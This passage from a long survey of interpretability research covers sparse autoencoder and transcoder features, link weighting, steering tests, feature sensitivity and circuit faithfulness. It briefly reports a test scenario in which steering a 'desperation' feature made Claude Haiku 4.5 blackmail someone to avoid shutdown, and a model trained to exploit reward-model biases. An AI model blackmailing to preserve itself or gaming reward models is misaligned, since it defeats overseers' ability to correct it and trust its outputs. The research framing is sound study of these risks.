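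Whether the tiling is stable is less certain. Gurnee and colleagues found nearly the same ranges in dictionaries of three sizes and call the division canonical, although they also saw some feature splitting. For example, three features cover the same stretch of about 20 to 45 characters, but one fires more on wide lines and another fires mainly near the limit. Bhalla and colleagues found less tidy features in Llama 3.1 8B for quantities such as years, colours and temperatures. Across five types of autoencoder, rebuilding a curve took many more features than the curve has dimensions, and the features were partly redundant. For years, some features fired every ten years, tracking the last digit, while others tracked the decade. The two studies used different models, layers and quantities, so they don't directly conflict.

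Bhalla and colleagues also tried to find such families automatically. Features on the same curve need not have similar decoder vectors, so they grouped features by whether they fire together more or less often than their individual firing rates would predict. This recovered the families for colours and temperature and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific writing. They consider the method a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

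Language models may not represent some ordered quantities along a simple curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for such curves in three open models. The representation of a table's column number varied mostly along one direction. The representation of a number's size, measured by its power of ten, took four or five directions with no clear order, and none of the 20 autoencoder features most responsive to size rose or fell steadily with it. In the plotted example for bracket depth, depths 2 to 10 have nearly identical vectors and only depth 0 stands apart, so what appeared to be a clean success is closer to a yes-or-no feature than to a scale.

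When a geometric description works, it can also apply to other tasks and models. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) identifies three attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B that respond more strongly as a sentence approaches a requested number of words. When earlier strings in a prompt all have the same length, these heads also track how close the current string is to that length. Their queries and keys lie on aligned curves, like those of Haiku's boundary heads.

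In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of added weights in Llama 3.1 8B to bring its character counts closer to an ideal helix, without training on the line breaks themselves. The model's average error in placing a break fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the benefit had come from changes outside the three dimensions that the helix describes.

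## Features that look alike but act differently

Activating examples were not enough to tell Haiku's newline features apart, and adding logit weights doesn't always help. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner describe features that have similar activating examples and logit weights but affect the model differently. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like findings a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

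### Two features for green

The researchers asked a model "What is the color of grass?" and told it to answer in one word. Two of the active cross-layer transcoder features seemed equally likely to be behind the answer, but suppressing one changed it from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. Both features fire on the word "green", mostly in code that mentions the colour, and their tokens with the highest logit weights are all related to green. They sit in similar middle layers and were active on the same prompt token.

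The two features drive different later features. The one that changed the answer connects to features for naming colours in various languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes. Some of these predict the next digits of a code, and others respond to the syntax around a code, as in "success: #6dbe5b".

A hexadecimal code gives a colour's red, green and blue content as three pairs of digits, from 00 (none) to FF (full), so pure green is 00FF00 and pure blue is 0000FF. If the second feature supplies "green" for such codes, suppressing it should affect the code the model gives. To test this, the researchers asked the model, "What is the hex value of green?" It normally answers 00FF00, but with this feature suppressed it answered 0000FF.

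This is good evidence because the links suggested the question, and the wrong answer was still a valid code for a primary colour. General damage to the model would more likely have produced a malformed code. However, the note doesn't report testing the colour-naming feature on this question. That feature may contribute to both answers, in which case the two features' roles are less distinct than their links suggest.

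In another example, three features seemed relevant to the colour of a sapphire. Closer reading of the activating examples was enough to identify one as a general colour feature. Another had "blue" among its top tokens, and its examples looked related to blue, but it was linked to features for red, green and blue as a set. The researchers reread its examples with this in mind and saw that the examples fitted the set better than blue alone. Only the third was consistently about naming the colour blue, and it was the only one whose suppression changed the answer, from "blue" to "red".

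### Weighting links by shared activity

Large fixed weights can connect things that never occur together, such as "IN" and "utions" in the one-layer model. The researchers therefore rank links by a measure known as TWERA, short for target-weighted expected residual attribution:

link from i to j = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here Vᵢⱼ is the fixed weight, aᵢ and aⱼ are the two features' activations, and E is an average over a large body of text. The fraction is the average activation of feature i at the tokens where feature j fires, weighted by how strongly j fires.

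Suppose a green feature always fires at strength 2. A "say green" feature fires at strength 1 on eight tokens, and the green feature is active on six of them. The fraction is 6 × 2 / 8 = 1.5, so a fixed weight of 0.5 gives a link of 0.75. A feature for baseball scores fires at strength 1 on 20 tokens, and the green feature is active on one of them. The fraction is 1 × 2 / 20 = 0.1, so a fixed weight of 3 gives a link of 0.3. The "say green" feature therefore has the stronger link to the green feature, although ranking by fixed weight alone would put the baseball feature first.

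The adjustment can rank a tiny fixed weight high just because two features often fire together. It also gives a link a score of zero if one feature always suppresses the other, however strong the inhibition, because the two never fire together. The measure covers only the direct path through the residual stream, so it omits information that attention heads move between tokens.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that TWERA gives results similar to a more direct estimate of how much each weight changes the model's predictions. That estimate removes only some of the misleading links. For a feature that fires on the ends of French words, the largest fixed weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking the weights by estimated effect moved these weights down, but some weights near the top still made the model's predictions worse.

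### Ranking features that look alike

To test whether the links help more generally, Goel, Kauvar and Turner collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in a group looked alike by the usual descriptions, but suppressing only one of them changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that one, and scored it by normalized rank:

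(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing averages 0.5. The researchers placed the correct feature in each position twice to cancel out any effect of the order in which Opus saw the candidates.

| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and logit weights | 0.446 |
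| Activating examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, a score of 0.457 means the correct feature ranked 2.8 on average, and a score of 0.355 means it ranked 2.4. Guessing would give an average rank of 3. The links therefore help, but Opus still often picked the wrong feature. The test also used only ten groups, and ranking the same group several times does not add independent cases.

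The researchers chose groups of features whose usual descriptions looked alike, so those descriptions were bound to do badly. The near-chance score therefore doesn't mean that activating examples are almost useless in general. The test shows that such groups exist and that the links add some information about them, but not how common the groups are.

The researchers also applied the method to several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one feature had links that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model blackmail someone when the researchers steered with it.

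### Steering beyond a feature's normal range

A successful steering test shows that a feature can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined a published feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on the names of people, films and other things the model knows little about. Under strong steering with this feature, the model declined to answer 79% of questions about unfamiliar names, up from 33%.

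Che and Li then changed the feature only at the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Setting it to the value reached under strong steering, which was higher than any they had seen without steering, raised the share by 12 points. The original steering had also covered the rest of the prompt, which may explain its larger effect.

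In a stricter test, they copied the feature's value from questions about unfamiliar names into matching questions about familiar ones. This reproduced only 12% of the natural difference in how often the model declined to answer, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The test can detect larger effects. In Pythia-70M, swapping the values of 147 features tied to subject–verb agreement between singular and plural sentences reproduced 95% of the difference in the model's preference for one verb form over the other.

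The desperation result is therefore evidence that the feature can push Haiku towards blackmail, but not that Haiku uses the feature when it misbehaves without steering. The colour results need similar caution because the researchers suppressed features by multiplying their activity by a negative number, and a transcoder feature's activity is never negative in normal use.

Suppressing a feature can also leave the output unchanged even when the model uses that feature. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of features behind the personas that chatbots adopt, reports that in a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was tied to. Other features may carry the same information and compensate. The hexadecimal feature could therefore contribute a little to "Green" in the grass question, even though suppressing it alone did not change the answer.

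### Classifying features from their weights

Goel, Kauvar and Turner needed text to measure which features fire together. Liu and Deng classify features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B using only the weights. They use de-embedding to find what activates a feature and logit weights to find which outputs it promotes.

A feature counts as semantic if its top tokens are spelled alike, have similar embeddings, and stand out clearly from the tokens below them. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B has "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest" among its top tokens. Averaged over layers, 24.0% of features in the 2B model and 25.6% in the 9B model pass all three tests when judged by the tokens they promote.

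The share of features that pass all three tests depends on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median value in a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In that layer, 12.5% of features would pass if the three tests were independent, and 50% if they always agreed. Moving the cutoffs from lenient to strict lowers the overall share from about 50% to 10%. The pattern across layers changes less with the cutoffs. In Gemma, the share is high in early layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end.

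Arad and colleagues used different measures and also found that middle-layer features often matched neither the tokens that activate them nor the tokens they promote. Token lists may therefore be least informative in the layers where much of the intermediate computation happens.

Many of Llama's early features recognise a coherent set of tokens, but few promote one. Many of its late features promote a coherent set, but few recognise one. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and its features' encoder and decoder vectors often point in similar directions. An early Gemma feature that recognises a word can therefore look as though it promotes that word. For example, the "primary" feature looked as though it promoted "primary" but failed to steer the model towards it.

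Liu and Deng ablated features in 16 layers across Gemma 2 9B and Llama. They paired each semantic feature with a control feature from the same layer that fired at the same position but failed all three tests. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing the control did. Removing the semantic feature also changed the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary much more, so the result is not just due to measuring a token that favours the semantic feature.

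The comparison probably still exaggerates the difference. The controls had decoder vectors of similar length, but Liu and Deng did not match how strongly the features fired. They tested each semantic feature on the text that activates it most, where the control was probably weaker, so ablating the control would usually have removed less from the residual stream. They also measured the size of the change but not its direction, so the result doesn't show that a feature raises the score of its top token.

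### Features that direct attention

Features can also act through the next layer's attention heads by changing what a token attends to or how much attention it receives. Liu and Deng looked for both roles by simulating how each head would divide a query feature's attention among all the features in the dictionary.

A query specialist is a feature that, in at least one head, gives more than 95% of its attention to ten features. A key hub is a feature that, in at least one head, receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten queries that attend to it most.

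| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These percentages compare each feature with the whole dictionary, but only a small fraction of the dictionary is ever active on any real text. Llama's percentages may be lower partly because its dictionary is twice the size of Gemma 2 9B's. Each feature is compared with more alternatives, and several features may share a role that one would fill in a smaller dictionary.

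Two findings suggest that the categories reflect something real. First, Gemma alternates between layers that attend only to nearby text and layers that can attend to all of it, and the number of specialists rises and falls with the same two-layer cycle. Llama has neither the alternating layers nor the cycle in specialists. Second, ablation had the predicted effects. Removing a query specialist changed the relevant head's attention more than removing a control did in 93–100% of pairs. Removing a key hub changed the attention it received from later tokens more than removing a control did in 88–98% of pairs, typically by a factor of 9 to 37. But the controls have the same weakness as before, and the hubs' effects were small, with median changes of at most 0.003 in the average share of attention.

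Activating examples show where a query specialist fires, but not what it makes the model attend to. Liu and Deng's method covers only direct effects on the output and on the next attention layer. It would probably classify both green features as semantic and give them nearly the same label, because they differ in the later features they drive.

### Labels that include effects

Most automatic labels are based only on examples that activate the feature. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested how well such labels describe both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. For inputs, they had a model write sentences that should activate the feature according to its label, then checked whether those sentences activated it more than neutral ones did. For outputs, they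 generated texts while steering with the feature and with two random features, then asked a judge which set of texts matched the label.

Labels based on activating examples usually described a feature's inputs better, while labels based on promoted tokens described its outputs better. For autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the judge picked the correct texts 49% of the time with labels based on activating examples and 57% with labels based on logit weights. Guessing would give 33%. Combining both kinds of information gave the best overall results.

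In one of the researchers' examples, a feature fires on text about business and financial competition and promotes words related to war. A label based only on its inputs or only on its outputs would be misleading, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Looking at outputs also helped the researchers find text that activates some Gemma features previously thought dead because no known input activated them.

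However, adding a list of promoted tokens assumes that a feature has roughly the same effect wherever it fires. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma 2 2B by removing the same feature in many contexts and comparing the changes in the logits. They looked first at features that are active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. Of the 239 features they selected, counting each task and autoencoder separately, only 3 changed the logits in a consistent direction when removed.

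Such features can still matter. In one task, the model must give the label that the prompt has assigned to certain words. Removing nine features together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active ones left it at 94% on average. The effect of removing a feature varies with the right answer. For example, removing a feature that helps the model copy a word may lower the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

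Features tied to stable facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions, but rarely to just one. Hoang and colleagues could not fit most of the features in either group to a clear pattern, so they may have missed some regularities. Still, no fixed list of words could describe what a copying feature promotes. Its label would have to name the operation, and testing that label would mean changing the word to be copied and seeing whether the feature's effect changes with it.

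## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Only the greater-than, addition and line-break studies trace a computation from its causes to its effects. All three started from a task the model performs. The studies that started from a single feature mostly explain either what activates that feature or what it does.

| Model | Unit studied | How researchers chose it | Direction traced | What they held fixed | Test that could have refuted the account | Still unexplained |
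|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | Arabic and base64 features | Easy for a program to check | Forward | LayerNorm's divisor, for logit weights | Comparison with a program's score; ablation | What computes the features |
| GELU-1L | Features for `('`, "it is", `'t` and "is" in religious text | One by index, two by how they fire on single tokens, one largely at random | Mainly back | Attention shares, the MLP's gradient, sometimes LayerNorm's divisor | Test prompts; swapping attention's output | The response to ह; what attention adds to `'t` |
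| GELU-2L | Python-dictionary feature | By index | Mainly back | The same, through two MLPs | Path patching; adding first-layer features | The second attention layer's role |
| GPT-2 small | Citation-semicolon feature | At random | Back | Attention shares, LayerNorm's divisor | Checking a blind guess against examples | Weaker firing outside citations |
| GPT-2 small | Later-year features in MLP10 | Activation varied most over 100 prompts | Both | Attention shares, LayerNorm's divisor | Keeping only the top features | Why feature 5315 lowers the score |
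| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Addition features | Influence on one answer | Both | Attention shares, normalization divisors, error terms | Suppressing or swapping features | Why heads attend to the two addends |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Character-count features | One prompt's graph, then a search of the dictionary | Both | Attention shares in the graph, explained separately | Changing the count; inserting `@@` | Next words that span several tokens |
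| Unnamed model | Two "green" features | Looked alike but acted differently | Forward | Links leave out attention heads | Asking for green's hexadecimal code | What activates each feature |

Some of these tests were much harder to pass than others. The test that swapped the 6-plus-9 feature for a 9-plus-9 feature would pass only if the model produced a particular wrong year, and it did. Keeping only the top MLP10 features tested how compact the description was, but it could hardly have shown that the features do something other than what was claimed.

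### A token and its context

The most common mechanism combines a detector for the current token with context from a few attention heads. The GELU-1L features mostly fit this pattern, as do the Python-dictionary and citation features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* describes another example from the blind studies, in which the trace pointed to "interview" as the current token, "in" two tokens earlier and a word such as "said" or "told" before that. The feature's examples confirmed that it fires on phrases like "said in an interview".

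Bricken and colleagues suggest that such features are common because an attention head mostly combines two inputs, while an MLP can respond to a combination of many tokens. One of their larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

Traces can miss how a feature depends on context. For the "caught" feature in GPT-2 small, nearly all the contributions came from the current token, and the team guessed that the feature fires on past-tense synonyms of "to catch", but the strongest examples contained only forms of "caught", always used as a participle. The feature fired at 19.97 on "He was caught" and at 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When the team replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the values were 16.45 and 9.00. The transcoders had lost much of the distinction, which may be why the trace missed it.

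Several features often share one function, as with Arabic script, base64 and the character count, so removing one of them can leave the model's behaviour intact. But Bricken and colleagues found only one feature devoted to DNA in their 4,096-feature dictionary. It may be inactive on the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long one it is the only active feature. A larger dictionary might split it into several features.

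Researchers also had to correct several of their first labels. The `('` feature responds to a Hindi letter, a feature thought to represent sums ending in 5 responds only to sums with a 6 and a 9, and a feature thought to represent blue represents red, green and blue as a set. Tracing led to two of these corrections. De-embedding revealed the Hindi letter, and links to later features revealed the set of colours. But the addition label changed because the researchers ran every possible sum, and the third base64 feature made sense once Chen decoded the strings.

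Traces also produced wrong labels, which examples then corrected. The guess about synonyms of "caught" came from fixed weights, which linked the feature to tokens such as "captured". A positive weight means that a token raises the feature's score, but the increase may be too small to make the feature fire.

### One prompt, one task or every input

The accounts cover different ranges of input. De-embedding a GELU-1L feature ranks the whole vocabulary, but the ranking depends on a gradient taken at one example. The fixed products between transcoder features apply to every input, but they don't show which connections matter on real text. For addition in Haiku, the grids cover every pair of numbers below 100, while the graph covers only 36 + 59.

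Holding attention fixed further limits what an account can explain. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths to the answer from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but it shows almost no influence from "National". The researchers suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting where attention heads look, an effect the graph cannot show.

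Model size also changes what a researcher can read directly. In a one-layer model, a feature's causes are tokens and attention heads. In GPT-2 small, the team often had to trace a later feature back to the layer-0 features that feed it, and then trace those back to tokens. Even after pruning, one of Anthropic's graphs often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so researchers group the features by hand.

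*ADAG* (2026) describes a way to automate this step. The method clusters a graph's components by their attribution profiles, which record what drives each component and what it contributes to, and writes a description of each cluster. The researchers tested it on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier manual studies had found that the model answers such questions by first recalling the state and then its capital. Automation makes the clustering repeatable, but someone still has to choose the number of clusters, which was 64 in this test.

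### How the choice of features biases the results

Bricken and colleagues chose features that a program could check. The linearization studies picked some features by index, and the Haiku studies picked features that mattered for a task the researchers could explain. Features chosen for convenience can show that such features exist, but not how common they are. The same is true of Anthropic's ten groups of look-alike features.

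Choosing features at random addresses this problem, but a researcher who already knows what a feature fires on may still look for a mechanism that fits. Of these studies, only the blind ones in GPT-2 small hid the expected answer from the analyst. The paper lists nine blind studies, seven of which followed stricter rules that hid which layer-0 features were active. The team scored five of the nine as successes, two as mostly successes and two as failures.

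These scores are somewhat generous. One of the five successes is a feature that the team correctly predicted would be largely uninterpretable, apart from sometimes firing on Cyrillic text, but this prediction explains little. The grading also depended on judgement. The team guessed "biology" for a feature that also covers chemistry, psychology and economics, and counted this as a failure. They correctly guessed that another feature fires on phrases about not offering or providing things, but tentatively and wrongly added that it might be particular to legal language. They counted this as mostly a success. Leaving out the Cyrillic feature, the team identified four of the nine features fairly clearly, which is still impressive given how many guesses were possible. All nine come from one layer of a small model, so the success rate may not carry over to larger models.

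Analyzing the citation feature before reading its strongest examples also kept an irrelevant detail out of its explanation. Many of those examples have a comma before the year, and someone who had read them first would probably have put the comma in the label. No comma feature appeared in the trace. The citation feature's activation was 12.48 on "(Leisman, 1976;" and 12.13 on "(Leisman 1976;", so the comma makes almost no difference.

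One of the failures might have passed a less careful check. The team guessed that a feature fires on phrases like "with a total estimated", and many of the feature's strongest examples fit that guess, but many of the weakest did not.

### Patterns in the strongest examples

Before researchers began training autoencoders on language models, they knew that strongly activating examples could mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They represented each of 624,712 sentences as a vector of 768 numbers from the model's last layer and treated each entry as a neuron. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most in each of four collections of text.

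Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection described, but the meaning differed between collections. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they were about characters taking out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie.

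To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been picked. Some sets came from neurons and some from random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. Others were random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% |
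| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern among the top ten sentences is little evidence that the model uses that direction. Across the four collections, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster furthest along a given direction differs from one collection to another. The researchers recommend testing an interpretation on several collections.

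The result from Bolukbasi and colleagues does not carry over directly to autoencoder features. They studied whole-sentence vectors and looked only at the ten sentences with the highest activation, while autoencoder features are trained to be inactive on most text. Features still scored far higher than neurons for interpretability when Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activation. But a narrow collection of text can mislead researchers in both settings, as it did for the `('` feature.

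### Text that should activate a feature but does not

Sampling weak activations still leaves out the text on which a feature is silent. A feature may fire only on harmful requests, for example, yet miss many of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens in four steps:

1. They collected 15 short passages that activate a feature, ten of them from the strongest examples.
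2. They gave the passages to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and asked for ten similar ones.
3. They ran the new passages through the model under study and its autoencoder.
4. They took the share of new passages that activated the feature as its sensitivity.

GPT-4.1-mini received no label for the feature, because a low score could then have meant that the label was wrong rather than that the feature had missed something.

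In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most of the features tested scored well on sensitivity, the share of new passages on which a feature fires. Among 1,347 features that an automated test had rated highly interpretable, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) fired on at most a fifth. Each feature was tested on only ten passages, so some of the 82 could be due to chance. If the passages were independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or lower about 15% of the time but 0.2 or lower less than 0.2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the 23.

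To check whether the new passages were just bad imitations, human annotators compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. Among generated passages that had failed to activate the feature, they judged 79% to be indistinguishable from the real examples. The figure was 83% for passages that had activated it.

The percentages describe fairly common and simple features. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when the passages were cut to about 20 tokens. These filters removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. They were more likely to remove features that depend on longer contexts, such as a passage's topic, and nobody knows whether those features are less sensitive.

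Sensitivity also falls as dictionaries grow, from an average of 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One possible cause is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues had identified earlier. The sparsity penalty favours using one feature instead of two, so a general feature for mathematics may not fire on algebra if a more specific feature already does. The Arabic feature's gaps look similar, because another Arabic feature fired on exactly the prefixes it missed. In such cases the dictionary still represents the text, but a label such as "Arabic script" covers more text than the single feature fires on. Tian and colleagues did not test how often related features fill each other's gaps.

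## How much of a model's computation the features account for

A case study might support four kinds of claim, which differ in how much of the model's computation the features have to capture. A researcher can learn something about the Arabic text a feature activates on even if the feature misses other Arabic text. Such gaps matter far more when the researcher wants to show that a model has no way of doing something.

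| Claim | Example | What the features have to capture |
|---|---|---|
| This feature does this | One "green" feature supplies the colour for hexadecimal codes | That feature's causes or effects |
| This behaviour works this way on these prompts | Haiku adds 36 and 59 along a rough path and a last-digit path | Every mechanism that matters much on those prompts |
| We know everything the model computes | No case study goes this far | Everything, on every input |
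| The model contains no mechanism of some kind | "This model has no way of deceiving its users" | Every place where such a mechanism could be |

A claim that something is present in a model can be true even if many features are missing. For example, Haiku uses its 6-plus-9 feature to work out the year of a citation, whatever else the transcoder missed. But a claim that something is absent is false if the features missed a single instance of it.

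Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and changing them changed the rhyme. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. In the other poems, either Haiku did not plan ahead or the dictionary had no features for the words Haiku planned, and the researchers could not tell which from the graphs.

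They apply the same lesson to safety. If their methods found no problem in a model, they would treat that as only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous mechanism, and a search detects it in a quarter of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing would then lower the probability of danger only from 10% to 7.7%. If the search detected the mechanism 99% of the time, finding nothing would lower the probability to 0.1%.

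Claims about how a behaviour works need less coverage than that, but several mechanisms often push towards the same output. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to appeal to reward models, which score answers during training, by doing things they were known to overrate, such as adding chocolate to recipes. When someone asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Its features for reward-model biases were only part of the explanation, although suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". In the graph, ordinary recipe features pushed towards chocolate more strongly, without involving the bias features.

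An explanation of how a model handles one prompt may also not apply to other prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines circuits, the parts of a model that matter most for a task, across six tasks and five models. For each example, the researchers selected the top 10% of parts by attribution score, then measured what share of them recurred in at least half of the task's examples. With one attribution method, the median share was 88.6% for attention heads and whole MLPs but only 3.9% for individual neurons.

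The heads and MLPs were consistent partly because they mattered for all the tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of neurons were much more specific to their tasks. The researchers report preliminary evidence that circuits made of features are not both consistent and task-specific.

### Why a high percentage of recovered loss can mislead

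Bricken and colleagues describe how much of the MLP their features explain as the question they are "least able to answer". Their partial answer replaces the MLP's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much of the MLP's benefit to prediction remains:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_features) / (L_removed − L_model)

Here L_model is the model's normal prediction loss, L_removed is the loss with the MLP's activity set to zero, and L_features is the loss with that activity replaced by the reconstruction. The 4,096-feature dictionary recovered 79%. A dictionary with 131,072 features and a low sparsity penalty recovered 94.5%.

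These percentages are averages over ordinary text, so anything rare barely affects them. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. If a dictionary had no Arabic features, and this raised the loss on every Arabic token by 1, the average loss would rise by only 0.0013. A mechanism that matters on one token in ten million would have no visible effect on the average.

Bricken and colleagues also expect a long tail, in which each further gain takes more features than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a million true features and that the k-th most useful one recovers loss in proportion to 1/k. The top 49,000 features, about 5%, would then recover 79% of the loss. Recovering 94.5% would take about 450,000, and more than half of the features would still be missing.

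Two other choices tend to raise the percentage. The measure counts every feature, including those that nobody can interpret and those that respond weakly to unrelated text. It also defines zero percent as the performance of the model with the MLP removed, which damages the model badly. Setting the MLP's activity to its average would usually do less harm, so the same reconstruction would recover a smaller percentage against that baseline.

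Loss can be expressed as the amount of training a model would need to reach it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, replaced one MLP of the small open model Pythia-160M with a transcoder. The loss rose to roughly that of the same model trained on only 25% of the data. Inserting a single autoencoder into the residual stream raised the loss further, to about that of the model trained on 10%.

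Despite these reservations, Bricken and colleagues think the 79% measures something real, because ablating individual features such as the Arabic one had the effects they expected. These ablations support claims about the features tested, but they provide little evidence about the missing 21% or about rare computations that hardly affect the total.

### Replacing every MLP at once

Covering all of a model's layers is harder than covering one. In the 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs with their largest cross-layer transcoder, which has 10 million features. The most likely next token was the same as the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or at least 80% confident, so easy predictions do not inflate this figure.

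Matching a model's top token is a lenient test, because a substitute might pass it while leaving out much of what the model computes. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimated which part of a model, at a given size, best reproduces the model's full output. In a variety of models, a small part made up mostly of early-layer components could reproduce the head of the output distribution (the most likely tokens).

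The larger model's MLP outputs were also harder to reconstruct. The normalized error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, even though Haiku's dictionary had three times as many features.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for their single-prompt graphs, which add the error terms back in. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than error terms, so it gives partial credit for nodes that are only partly explained. The replacement score counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. One of their example graphs scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A gap like this is expected because if features and tokens explain 80% of the input at each of two successive steps, they explain only 64% of the influence from end to end.

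Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they chose to try. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model's computation the features account for, because a satisfying graph can still have large error terms. They say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Features and error terms in subject–verb agreement

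A more direct test is to keep only the features in a proposed explanation and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) did this for subject–verb agreement in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does" rather than "do". They used autoencoders for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer, and treated each feature and each error term as a node in the model's computation. They then used gradients to estimate each node's effect on the choice between the two verb forms, and kept the nodes with the largest effects.

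They then set every other node to its average over the test sentences and measured

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's average preference for one verb form over the other. M is the full model, C is the proposed circuit, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. A circuit scores 1 if it reproduces the full preference and 0 if it does no better than the averages. Marks and colleagues left out the first third of the layers, which mostly process specific words, because the words in the test sentences differed from those used to find the circuit.

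| Model | Features and error terms needed for most of the behaviour | Neurons needed for half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | About 100 | About 1,500 |
| Gemma 2 2B | About 500 | About 50,000 |

The comparison favours the features because each error term is a whole vector, which can carry as much information as many neurons. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error terms. Removing them from the attention layers and MLPs did moderate damage, but removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful even a large circuit could be.

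The circuits they interpreted in detail were much smaller. For subject-verb agreement across a clause such as "that the managers like", they examined 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, while others detect the end of the clause and help carry that information past it. Each circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it accounts for only about a fifth of the model's preference for the correct verb form.

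Removing only a few of the circuit's nodes left the model unable to choose the right verb, even with every error term in place. These features are therefore necessary for the task, though not sufficient on their own.

Incomplete circuits can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They improved it by removing features that a person judged irrelevant to the task, such as those related to gender. This requires finding only the features that carry the unwanted information.

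### What the error terms contribute

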